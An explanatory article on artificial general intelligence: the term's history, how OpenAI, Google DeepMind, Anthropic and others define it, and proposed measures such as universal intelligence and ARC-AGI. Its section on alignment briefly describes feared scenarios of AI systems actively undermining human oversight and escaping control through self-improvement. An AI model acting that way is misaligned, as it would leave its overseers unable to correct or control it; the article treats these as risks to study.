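# Artificial general intelligence as a contested goal: what developers mean by it and why insiders doubt it will be built responsibly

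## What is artificial general intelligence, and how did it become a company goal?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad competence at or above the human level. A single such system could draft a contract, diagnose an illness, repair a program and learn a job nobody had prepared it for. People dispute how broad and how competent it has to be. The primer *AGI*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, defines AGI in the usual way, as a hypothetical system that would match or exceed human abilities "across the vast majority of cognitive tasks". In September 2026, however, the president of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that the AGI era had begun, which others denied.

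The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is less than thirty years old, and for its first decade only a small circle of researchers used it. Several companies now say they are building AGI. Some of their employees have resigned, saying they do not trust the companies to build it safely.

### Breadth and level of ability

For most of the history of AI, working systems were narrow, meaning that engineers built each one for a single task or a few related tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is much broader. Its developers train it to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and in the process it acquires abilities that nobody taught it separately, such as translating, summarising and writing code.

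"General" refers to how many kinds of task a system can do, not how well it does them. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the science journalist George Musser points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but useless for everything else, whereas the first large language models were general though barely articulate.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, turns this distinction into a grid. One axis is "generality", the range of tasks a system can do, and the other is "performance", how well it does them compared with people. Its ratings date from September 2023, so the grid illustrates how the two scales work but doesn't show where AI stands now.

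| Performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
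| Superhuman: better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so a program's English is compared with that of people who can read and write English. To earn a grade, a general system must reach at least that level on most tasks, though it may do far better on a few. The language models of 2023 were "Competent" at short essays and simple coding, but Morris and colleagues graded them "Emerging" because they were weaker at most other tasks. Researchers call such an uneven profile "jagged".

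The grid is cruder about breadth than about skill, since a system can only be narrow or general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) offers a scale for breadth as well, and one of its levels is successful work across most human cognitive domains. A scale seems right, because a system that could handle half the work of an office would fit neither column of the grid well.

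Much of the disagreement over AGI is about how much weight to give breadth and how much to give performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because a model that has mastered language can take on an open-ended set of tasks. Morris and colleagues reply that breadth is not sufficient, because a model that can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct does not yet perform well enough. They could agree with Agüera y Arcas about everything the 2023 models did and still disagree about whether to call them AGI.

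Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. It occupies the bottom right-hand cell of the grid, for systems that are both general and superhuman. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, sets a higher bar. It defines AGI as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, while a superintelligence must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The gap between the two is wide, and a system could remain in it for some time. Genewein and colleagues also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because existing models already are.

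The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, calls the human level "an arbitrary point" that he and his early colleagues always expected machines to pass. According to Musser, many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence.

### Where the term came from

The researchers who founded the field of artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College in 1956 hoped to build machines with human-level intelligence. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's pioneers, wrongly predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By the 1990s many researchers avoided talk of human-level AI for fear of looking foolish, and money and academic respect went to narrower problems with checkable results.

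The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud asked what would happen to the balance of power if armies could automate their own production. He used the term for AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The systems did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace people in running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

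Gubrud argued that people, not materials, set the limits on military production. People tire, make mistakes and resist "being herded into senseless wars". Machines that could do their thinking would remove that limit, and they could be copied without twenty years of schooling. Each government would then fear that a rival might get there first and feel pressure to start early. He also raised an older worry, that AI systems that reach the human level could help improve themselves, set off an "explosion of intelligence" and escape human control. The paper where the term AGI began therefore already included the two fears that now surround it, a race and a loss of control.

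Hardly anyone noticed the phrase "artificial general intelligence" at first, and a second group came up with it independently a few years later. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI with the working title "Real AI", which was too provocative because narrow AI is real too. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-authored, gives 2001. Goertzel had rejected "strong AI", partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insult to other people's systems, and partly because philosophers already used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. He did not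 love the new name either, conceding that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

The book described AGI as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that could learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were made, whereas Gubrud's test was whether a machine could take over a person's work. OpenAI's later definition, which refers to economically valuable work, is closer to Gubrud's.

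A research community formed slowly around the name. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, Goertzel recalled a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. He realised there how many AI researchers were "secretly harboring AGI interests" and keeping quiet to protect their reputations. A full conference followed in Memphis in 2008, and then one every year.

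In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that people who used the term "artificial general intelligence" wanted to return the field to its original goal after projects such as Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time but outside this group, considered the term "a pejorative" because it divided researchers into those pursuing the real prize and those supposedly wasting their time. She adds that some of the narrow work, including teaching computers to play games, later helped advance machine intelligence, and the history of DeepMind, the first major company to pursue AGI, supports her point.

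### How companies took up the goal

Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Google DeepMind says the company began in 2010 to build general AI systems. Hassabis stated that goal publicly in August 2010, on stage in San Francisco, according to a magazine profile excerpted by SPE, the petroleum engineers' society. The London Review of Books reported in 2016 that he planned first to "solve intelligence" and then to use that to solve everything else.

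DeepMind pursued the first step largely through games. An early program learned to play 49 Atari games from the pixels on the screen and an instruction to maximise the score. Each game was a narrow task, but the same learning method worked across all of them, which was the kind of generality the founders wanted. A later program, AlphaGo, beat a world champion at Go. Google bought the company in 2014 and afterwards merged it with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. Hassabis leads the combined company, Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models.

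OpenAI followed in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its backers included Elon Musk, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Sam Altman, later its chief executive. Fortune (2015) reported donations of $1 billion, of which the organisation expected to spend only a tiny fraction over the next few years. The founders promised to work for the benefit of humanity, free of any need to make money. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces the press release in which they argued that this freedom would let them "better focus on a positive human impact".

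OpenAI at first wrote of "human-level AI", and put "AGI" into its Charter in 2018. The danger of such AI was part of the case for OpenAI from the beginning. Nonprofit Quarterly (2015) quoted the founders as saying that it was hard to imagine how much good it could do, and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do if people built or used it wrongly. Musk had already called AI perhaps the "biggest existential threat" to mankind. OpenAI has since taken large outside investments and adopted a for-profit form.

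In 2021, former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and presents safety as its reason for existing. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board, started xAI in 2023. According to METR, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek have all said they intend to build AGI. Companies that train the most capable models are called frontier developers.

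Genewein and colleagues write that within a decade AGI went from "far-fetched speculation" to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations. Legg, who co-wrote the paper, was part of that change.

### Alignment and the fear of losing control

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. It is separate from ability. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will tend to do, such as how willingly it takes risks, and they leave these tendencies out of their proposed test of progress towards AGI. A system could therefore get the top score for every faculty in that test and still behave in ways nobody wanted.

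Developers train a language model by strengthening whatever behaviour scores well, which may differ from what they intended, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. A wrong aim does limited damage in a narrow system such as a Go program, which would only play Go badly, but a general system could pursue a wrong aim in any task people give it. The METR primer notes that a system running important functions of a company, an army or a government would also have power and resources to misuse. METR uses "loss of control" to cover everything from people gradually giving up oversight to systems actively undermining it.

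The worry grows if AI systems can improve themselves. AI research is cognitive work, so a system with general ability could do some of it, and the better systems that resulted could do more. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Digital systems also have advantages over human staff. Genewein and colleagues note that operators can speed up a system's thinking with more hardware and can copy it together with everything it has learned, though the copies would presumably have the same flaws.

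It is very uncertain how fast any of this would happen. Genewein and colleagues call sustained runaway growth a strong assumption, since friction normally slows such processes long before they become explosive. They also allow that AGI may be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet. MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser described the task then known as "Friendly AI" as making sure that the first self-improving machines would be friendly to humans and stay that way. Goertzel thought this description carried "an awful lot of assumptions" and would put off researchers who saw other dangers or other remedies.

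These objections apply mostly to the scenario in which an AI suddenly improves itself. They are weaker against the simpler worry that a capable system could have the wrong aims and a position of trust, which doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Some people in the industry share the fear. METR notes that AI executives as well as academics signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

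### The two disputes

People still disagree about what counts as AGI. Genewein and colleagues define it as performance at the median human level. In 2023, Suleyman, by then a former DeepMind executive, and his co-author Michael Bhaskar defined it as a machine better than the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists their definition among many competing ones. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines and told Scientific American that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan".

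*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) objects on more practical grounds that AI abilities do not all arrive together, so there is no clear point at which AGI has been reached. It says governments should instead watch for particular dangerous skills, such as sophisticated cyberattacks or expert virology. A system could threaten national security and still not qualify as AGI because it lacks an ordinary skill such as folding clothes. That is a good reason to keep the term out of safety rules, but it still matters because companies have tied their missions to it, and in one case a contract worth billions.

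The other dispute is whether the companies building AGI can be trusted to do it responsibly. OpenAI's founders offered their non-profit structure as an answer in 2015, and the people who left to start Anthropic offered another. Since then, employees have resigned from both companies with public warnings, and the companies have defended their conduct. The evidence consists of testimony, documents and what the companies did when caution required sacrifices, so benchmarks cannot settle the dispute. Disagreement over definitions complicates it further, because a developer that promises special care once it reaches AGI can decide when the promise applies if it also decides what counts as AGI.

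## How do the developers define AGI?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each described what they are trying to build. Their descriptions differ on whom the system must outperform, at what kind of work, and whether it must be put to use. Meta and xAI have been vaguer about their goals.

### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which was still on the company's website in June 2026, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter also promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and help it. When this promise applies depends on the definition of AGI, and each part of that definition can be read in several ways.

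OpenAI's definition requires AGI to be "highly autonomous" but doesn't specify how much autonomy is enough. Morris and colleagues describe six levels of autonomy, from no AI, through AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert, to an agent that works entirely by itself. They separate autonomy from ability because a company could build an AGI and choose not to let it act alone. OpenAI's definition combines the two. A model that designs bridges superbly but needs an engineer to sign every drawing might not count as AGI, but it would count once someone dropped that requirement, even if the model hadn't changed. OpenAI's leaders have not always used the phrase "highly autonomous". In 2019, two of its founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, instead wrote "automated systems" in *The OpenAI Mission*, which is much weaker because it also covers simple machines such as a car wash.

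"Outperform humans" does not specify which humans. Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that the comparison could be with the best person at each task, a random person, an average of humanity, or many people together. Morris and colleagues interpret the phrase strictly, matching OpenAI's threshold to their "Exceptional" level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The Charter does not require that reading, and an employer might well replace staff with a much weaker system if it were cheap enough.

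The word "outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. Burnell and colleagues observe that a system that fixes a coding bug in one minute is much more useful than one that needs six hours, even if both get it right. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people an AI system is compared with may use AI themselves. If they may, the human standard rises with every new model that people can buy.

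The phrase "most economically valuable work" causes the most trouble, because "most" can be measured in different units, such as workers or pay. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 40 do desk work for $120,000 a year each and 60 do manual work for $50,000 each. A system that outperforms every desk worker but no manual worker would cover only 40% of workers, so it would not be AGI by headcount. It would be AGI by pay, because desk workers earn $4.8 million of the $7.8 million total, or about 62%.

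If competition from the system pushes desk wages down to $50,000, desk work is worth $2 million out of $5 million, or 40%. The system then no longer qualifies by either count, although it is as capable as before. Using wages from a fixed base year would avoid this, but the Charter doesn't specify one. The result also depends on whether one counts jobs or tasks. If every desk job consists of ten equally valuable tasks and the system is better at nine of them, it covers 90% of the tasks in those jobs but no complete job.

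Manual work counts in this example because the Charter doesn't exclude it. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did not mean to include it, since the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. But the Charter dates from 2018, so the closure is weak evidence of what OpenAI meant then. Older ideas of a generally intelligent machine did include manual work. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could grease a car as well as read Shakespeare, and a test often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. Whatever the motive, this change made the definitions easier to meet.

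Morris and colleagues credit the Charter definition with judging a system by what it can do rather than how it works, and with suggesting a yardstick. They object that economic value may miss parts of intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, though they concede that these show up indirectly in book and film sales or a chief executive's success. They also object that a system creates economic value only when people use it, so laws or customs could keep a very capable system from ever qualifying as AGI. This second objection seems weaker, because "outperform humans" can also describe what a system would do if someone gave it the job, even if nobody has.

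OpenAI also has a looser definition. On a web page headed *Our vision for the future of AGI*, the company describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This definition mentions neither autonomy nor economics, so a system that only answered questions could meet it.

OpenAI's most recent statement of its aims, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), repeats that the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but it does not define AGI. It uses the abbreviation twice, compared with twelve times in the Charter. The Charter's 2018 wording therefore remains OpenAI's most exact definition, though the company now relies on it less.

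### Google DeepMind's levels and cognitive profile

Google DeepMind's short 2025 definition of AGI, quoted by Fletcher and Khan, is "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". To meet it, AI only has to match humans at those tasks, and manual work doesn't count.

Morris and colleagues propose a grid of what "as capable as humans" might mean, with thresholds at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. They don't treat any single level as the point at which AGI is achieved, though they think "Competent" best fits many earlier definitions of AGI and that reaching it may bring rapid social change.

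Several of their choices are the opposite of OpenAI's or settle questions OpenAI left open. A system can qualify by demonstrating its abilities, even if nobody puts it to work. Physical skills make a system more general but are optional. The researchers require a system to be able to learn new tasks, reasoning that no developer can prepare it for every possible use in advance. It must also recognize when to ask a person for help. The researchers do not say which tasks make up the test or how many a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

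In 2026 Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, proposed describing a system by a profile of ten mental faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, meaning the production of speech, text, movements or computer commands
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and holding back an impulse

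The last two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the earlier ones at once. Testers would give the same tasks to the system and to a large sample of people under the same conditions, then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty.

The result is ten percentages rather than one grade, so strong reasoning cannot make up for a poor memory. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the human median on any one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten should do well in many settings. One at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from that. They do not call any of these profiles AGI.

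The two Google DeepMind schemes also compare machines with different groups of people. Morris and colleagues use adults who already have the skill being tested, while Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. A model could outscore nearly everyone in that sample on legal knowledge and still score below most lawyers. The profiles Burnell and colleagues publish are of hypothetical systems, because good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition are still scarce.

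### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he calls AGI an imprecise term that has picked up hype and science-fiction associations. He describes powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything at a computer that a person working remotely can do, and it can work alone on a task for days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its developer can run millions of copies, each working perhaps ten to a hundred times faster than a person.

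This is a much higher standard than "Competent", and partly a different kind, since speed and the number of copies depend on how many chips a company owns as well as on how capable its model is. The comparison with Nobel laureates is hard to test, because the prize is given for discoveries rather than test scores.

Fletcher and Khan report that Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, prefers the term "transformative AI" and defines it using the Economic Turing Test. An AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and it passes if the employer decides to hire it. Transformative AI arrives when AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. Mann thus answers the question the Charter leaves open by choosing pay as the measure, and he requires only that the system be good enough to hire. The system in the invented economy, with 62% of wages, would meet his threshold. However, METR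 notes that "transformative AI" usually refers to social change on the scale of the industrial revolution, so this term also has competing meanings.

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some existing models may already be a kind of AGI, since Claude can code about as well as the company's top engineers. The three of them could disagree about how close the same model brings Anthropic to AGI.

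### Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2024 that he did not have a "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI. Hanna and Bender (2025) cite this remark in *The Myth of AGI* as evidence that the term lacks a precise meaning. In a July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg promised everyone "personal superintelligence", an AI that helps people pursue their own goals, and contrasted this with rivals who want to automate all valuable work. The letter describes the technology's purpose but does not specify how capable an AI must be to qualify.

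Elon Musk's xAI began with the stated purpose of understanding the universe, which sets no threshold for AGI. Musk has predicted "full AGI by 2029", according to a news report cited by METR. In a 2024 interview, he took AGI to mean AI smarter than the smartest human. That is close to superintelligence on the scale of Morris and colleagues, so his forecasts and Google DeepMind's are about different events.

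Microsoft backs OpenAI and also builds its own models. Mustafa Suleyman, who joined the company in 2024, has written that people often see AGI as the point at which AI matches human performance "at all tasks". Taken literally, this would rule out a system that fell short at even one task. He had earlier proposed a test for what he called "artificial capable intelligence", in which an AI has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Morris and colleagues like the emphasis on a long, complicated task in the real world, but they warn that a test based only on profit could encourage the wrong aims. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has named economic growth of 10% a year as the sign of true AGI, a sign that no laboratory test of a model could detect.

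### One system, several verdicts

The definitions line up as follows on five points.

| Definition | Physical work | Autonomy | Learning new tasks | Human standard | Ability or economic effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Not excluded | Essential | No mention | Unspecified, but AI must do better | Unclear |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent" level | Optional | Separate scale | Essential | Median skilled adult | Ability |
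| Burnell and colleagues, profile | Movement is one kind of output | No separate score | One of ten faculties | Adults with secondary education | Ability |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Only through a computer | Essential, for days or weeks | No mention | Nobel Prize winner | Ability |
| Mann's "transformative AI" | Not excluded | As much as the job needs | As much as the job needs | Someone worth hiring | An employer's decision |
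| Nadella's growth test | No mention | No mention | No mention | None | Economic effect |

A hypothetical system in the economy of 100 workers does today's desk work better than 95% of the professionals in each field and can work for weeks without supervision. It cannot do manual work or learn a procedure invented after its training ends, and no one employs it yet because regulators have not approved it.

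This system meets OpenAI's Charter definition if "most economically valuable work" is measured by pay, but not if it is measured by headcount. If "outperform humans" means performing at the 99th percentile, it fails on both measures. It easily meets Google DeepMind's one-sentence definition. Its scores would place it at the "Expert" level in Morris and colleagues' framework, but they regard learning as a precondition of generality, so it may not count as a general system. Its cognitive profile would be high nearly everywhere but very low on learning, which Burnell and colleagues would call a significant weakness. It falls short of the Nobel laureates Amodei uses as his standard. It would probably pass Mann's test if employers could try it, but they can't. It has added nothing to the economic growth that Nadella uses as his measure.

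In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) carried out a similar exercise on real systems, using sources published in 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, batteries of psychological tests or how efficiently a system learns. Under economic definitions, the claim could not be judged without evidence that AI had replaced workers. A single author chose and scored the definitions, so another scorer might get somewhat different results, and newer models might change some verdicts. The explanation for the split, that these definitions measure different things, is still convincing. More data about AI will therefore not by itself bring them into agreement.

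Hanna and Bender argue, less charitably, that most definitions suit the economic arrangements of the people who offer them. Fletcher and Khan likewise call company definitions political instruments that legitimise existing business models. This explanation has some merit, but it fits some cases badly. Amodei's high bar makes it harder for Anthropic to announce success, and OpenAI chose its wording years before it had ChatGPT to sell. Aguilera Briones argues more carefully that a company's stake in a definition makes the definition suspect as a public standard, though not false.

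### Executives who doubt the term

Altman has criticised the term AGI for years while running OpenAI, whose mission depends on it. In 2024 he told an interviewer that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. In January 2025 he called it "a very sloppy term" in a Bloomberg interview that PYMNTS summarised in *Sam Altman*. OpenAI had by then defined five levels of progress, and Altman said that each level had people who would call it AGI. By August 2025 he was calling it "not a super useful term".

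Fortune (2025) reported that the AI pioneer Andrew Ng and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, both called AGI "overhyped". Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted in April 2025 that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but a few months later he urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in February 2025 that it would be "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for the company to claim an AGI milestone.

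In March 2025 OpenAI said that it had once expected AGI to arrive suddenly, but now expected a series of increasingly useful systems, of which the first AGI would be only one. If abilities improve gradually and unevenly, any threshold for AGI is somewhat arbitrary, and a company may reasonably prefer to discuss particular abilities instead.

The goal OpenAI offered in place of AGI was no better defined. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*, Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, aimed to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would "define what that means" when the time came rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. This goal could be easier to check than AGI, but only if the company writes down the test beforehand. The same article notes that OpenAI and Microsoft had just agreed on a procedure for confirming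 AGI, with large sums depending on it.

According to Windows Central, Altman later said of AGI on a podcast that "we never defined that". Taken literally, this is wrong, since OpenAI had published a definition in 2018. He may have meant that the definition was never exact enough to apply, which is fair.

At a briefing in September 2026, Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, welcomed reporters to the AGI era but told them that AGI remained a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that Brockman was treating AGI as a marketing term. The promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a rival and assist it still depends on how close that rival is to AGI.

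## Can general intelligence be measured?

There is no generally accepted test for AGI, according to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published by the AGI Society, which runs the field's conference and journal. Researchers have still tried for two decades to replace verbal definitions with a numerical measure. One proposal is a formula meant to cover every possible machine, another measures how efficiently a system learns, and the most detailed adapts the intelligence tests psychologists give to people. Each proposal requires someone to decide first which tasks to include and how much weight to give each.

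### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed many experts' informal definitions of intelligence into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wanted an absolute measure that could apply to a person, a dog or a chess program. They did not want a version of IQ, which places a person within a population, because the population of machines would change with every new model and some machines might be many orders of magnitude better than others.

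In their set-up an agent acts, and its environment returns an observation and a reward. The reward takes the place of instructions, much as experimenters use food to guide an animal that cannot understand what they want. The universal intelligence of an agent is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- Υ (upsilon) is the score, and π is the agent.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward is limited. The sum runs over all of them.
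- V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2 to the power −K(μ) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

A row of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A random string of the same length almost certainly has no short description.

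Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but an examiner would mark that answer wrong. They conclude that intelligence tests already treat a preference for simplicity as intelligent, and under their weighting, agents with that preference score higher.

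Suppose, for example, that chess took 10 bits to describe and a much simpler game took 3, so that their weights were 1/1,024 and 1/8. A program that earned the full reward of 1 at chess and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.001. A program that earned only 0.2 at the simpler game and nothing elsewhere would score 0.025, about 25 times as much. Legg and Hutter argue similarly that Deep Blue would score below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

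Nobody can compute the score exactly. To confirm K(μ), one would have to check every shorter program to see whether it also describes the environment. Some of those programs never stop running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which ones. A longer search may find a shorter description, but generally cannot rule out an even shorter one. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the formula into a usable test, which they acknowledged was "not straightforward".

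The choice of weights is a more serious problem. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. Legg and Hutter expect the difference between reasonable languages to be small, but a difference of 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand. Any environment as complicated as a hospital would have a tiny weight, so a machine could become far better at human work with hardly any change in its score.

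### Efficient learning and the ARC-AGI tests

Universal intelligence depends on how well an agent performs, regardless of how it acquired its ability. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that measuring skill alone is a mistake, because a developer can produce skill by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes him as calling intelligence a process and skill "the output of that process".

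Chollet's definition considers the range of tasks, how far they differ from what the system has met before, the knowledge it started with, and the experience it needed. If two systems reach the same skill at the same unfamiliar tasks, the one that started with less knowledge and needed less practice is more intelligent. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, applied a similar standard to current models when he told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to devour the entire internet.

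Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI), consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a hidden rule has changed them, such as "fill in every enclosed shape". The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require little knowledge beyond objects, counting and simple geometry, and each has a different rule so that memorised answers help little.

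Developers made progress on the first version of ARC-AGI partly by using vast amounts of computation, and a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed. Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in its 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles. By April 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 85% (Doroshenko, 2026). Test conditions differed, but the low 2025 scores are clearly out of date.

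*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on the puzzles could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Because accuracy does not show this difference, the third version of the test measures efficiency more directly. It puts the test-taker into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and counts the moves needed to work out the goal and reach it. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an AI beats the test when it needs no more moves than people do, averaged over private environments it has never seen. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that connected it to the test.

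Counting moves makes people and machines easy to compare, and it captures part of what Chollet meant by efficiency. It leaves out the computation a system uses between moves and the number of similar games it saw in training, although Chollet's definition was supposed to account for prior experience. A developer could therefore raise a system's score with the methods the definition was meant to discount.

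Aguilera Briones also worries that ARC-AGI may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. A system could know more than an educated adult in most subjects and still do badly on the test. *On a measure of intelligence* expresses doubt that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. That doubt seems right, since patients want a doctor who already knows medicine, however quickly someone else could learn it. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, itself cautions that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI.

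### A test for the "well-educated adult"

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from human psychology and defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a "well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about language models.

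Some researchers divide cognition into parts using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which underlies most major intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory by giving many people many tests and using factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which scores rise and fall together. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with dozens of narrow abilities, such as spatial scanning, at the bottom and broad abilities, such as reasoning, above them. At the top is a general factor called *g*, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on others.

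Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten domains from the theory and make each worth 10% of the total. The scores below are the percentages of available marks that the two models they tested earned in each domain.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 60 | 100 |
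| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | Choose the flat shape that folds into a given cube | 0 | 40 |
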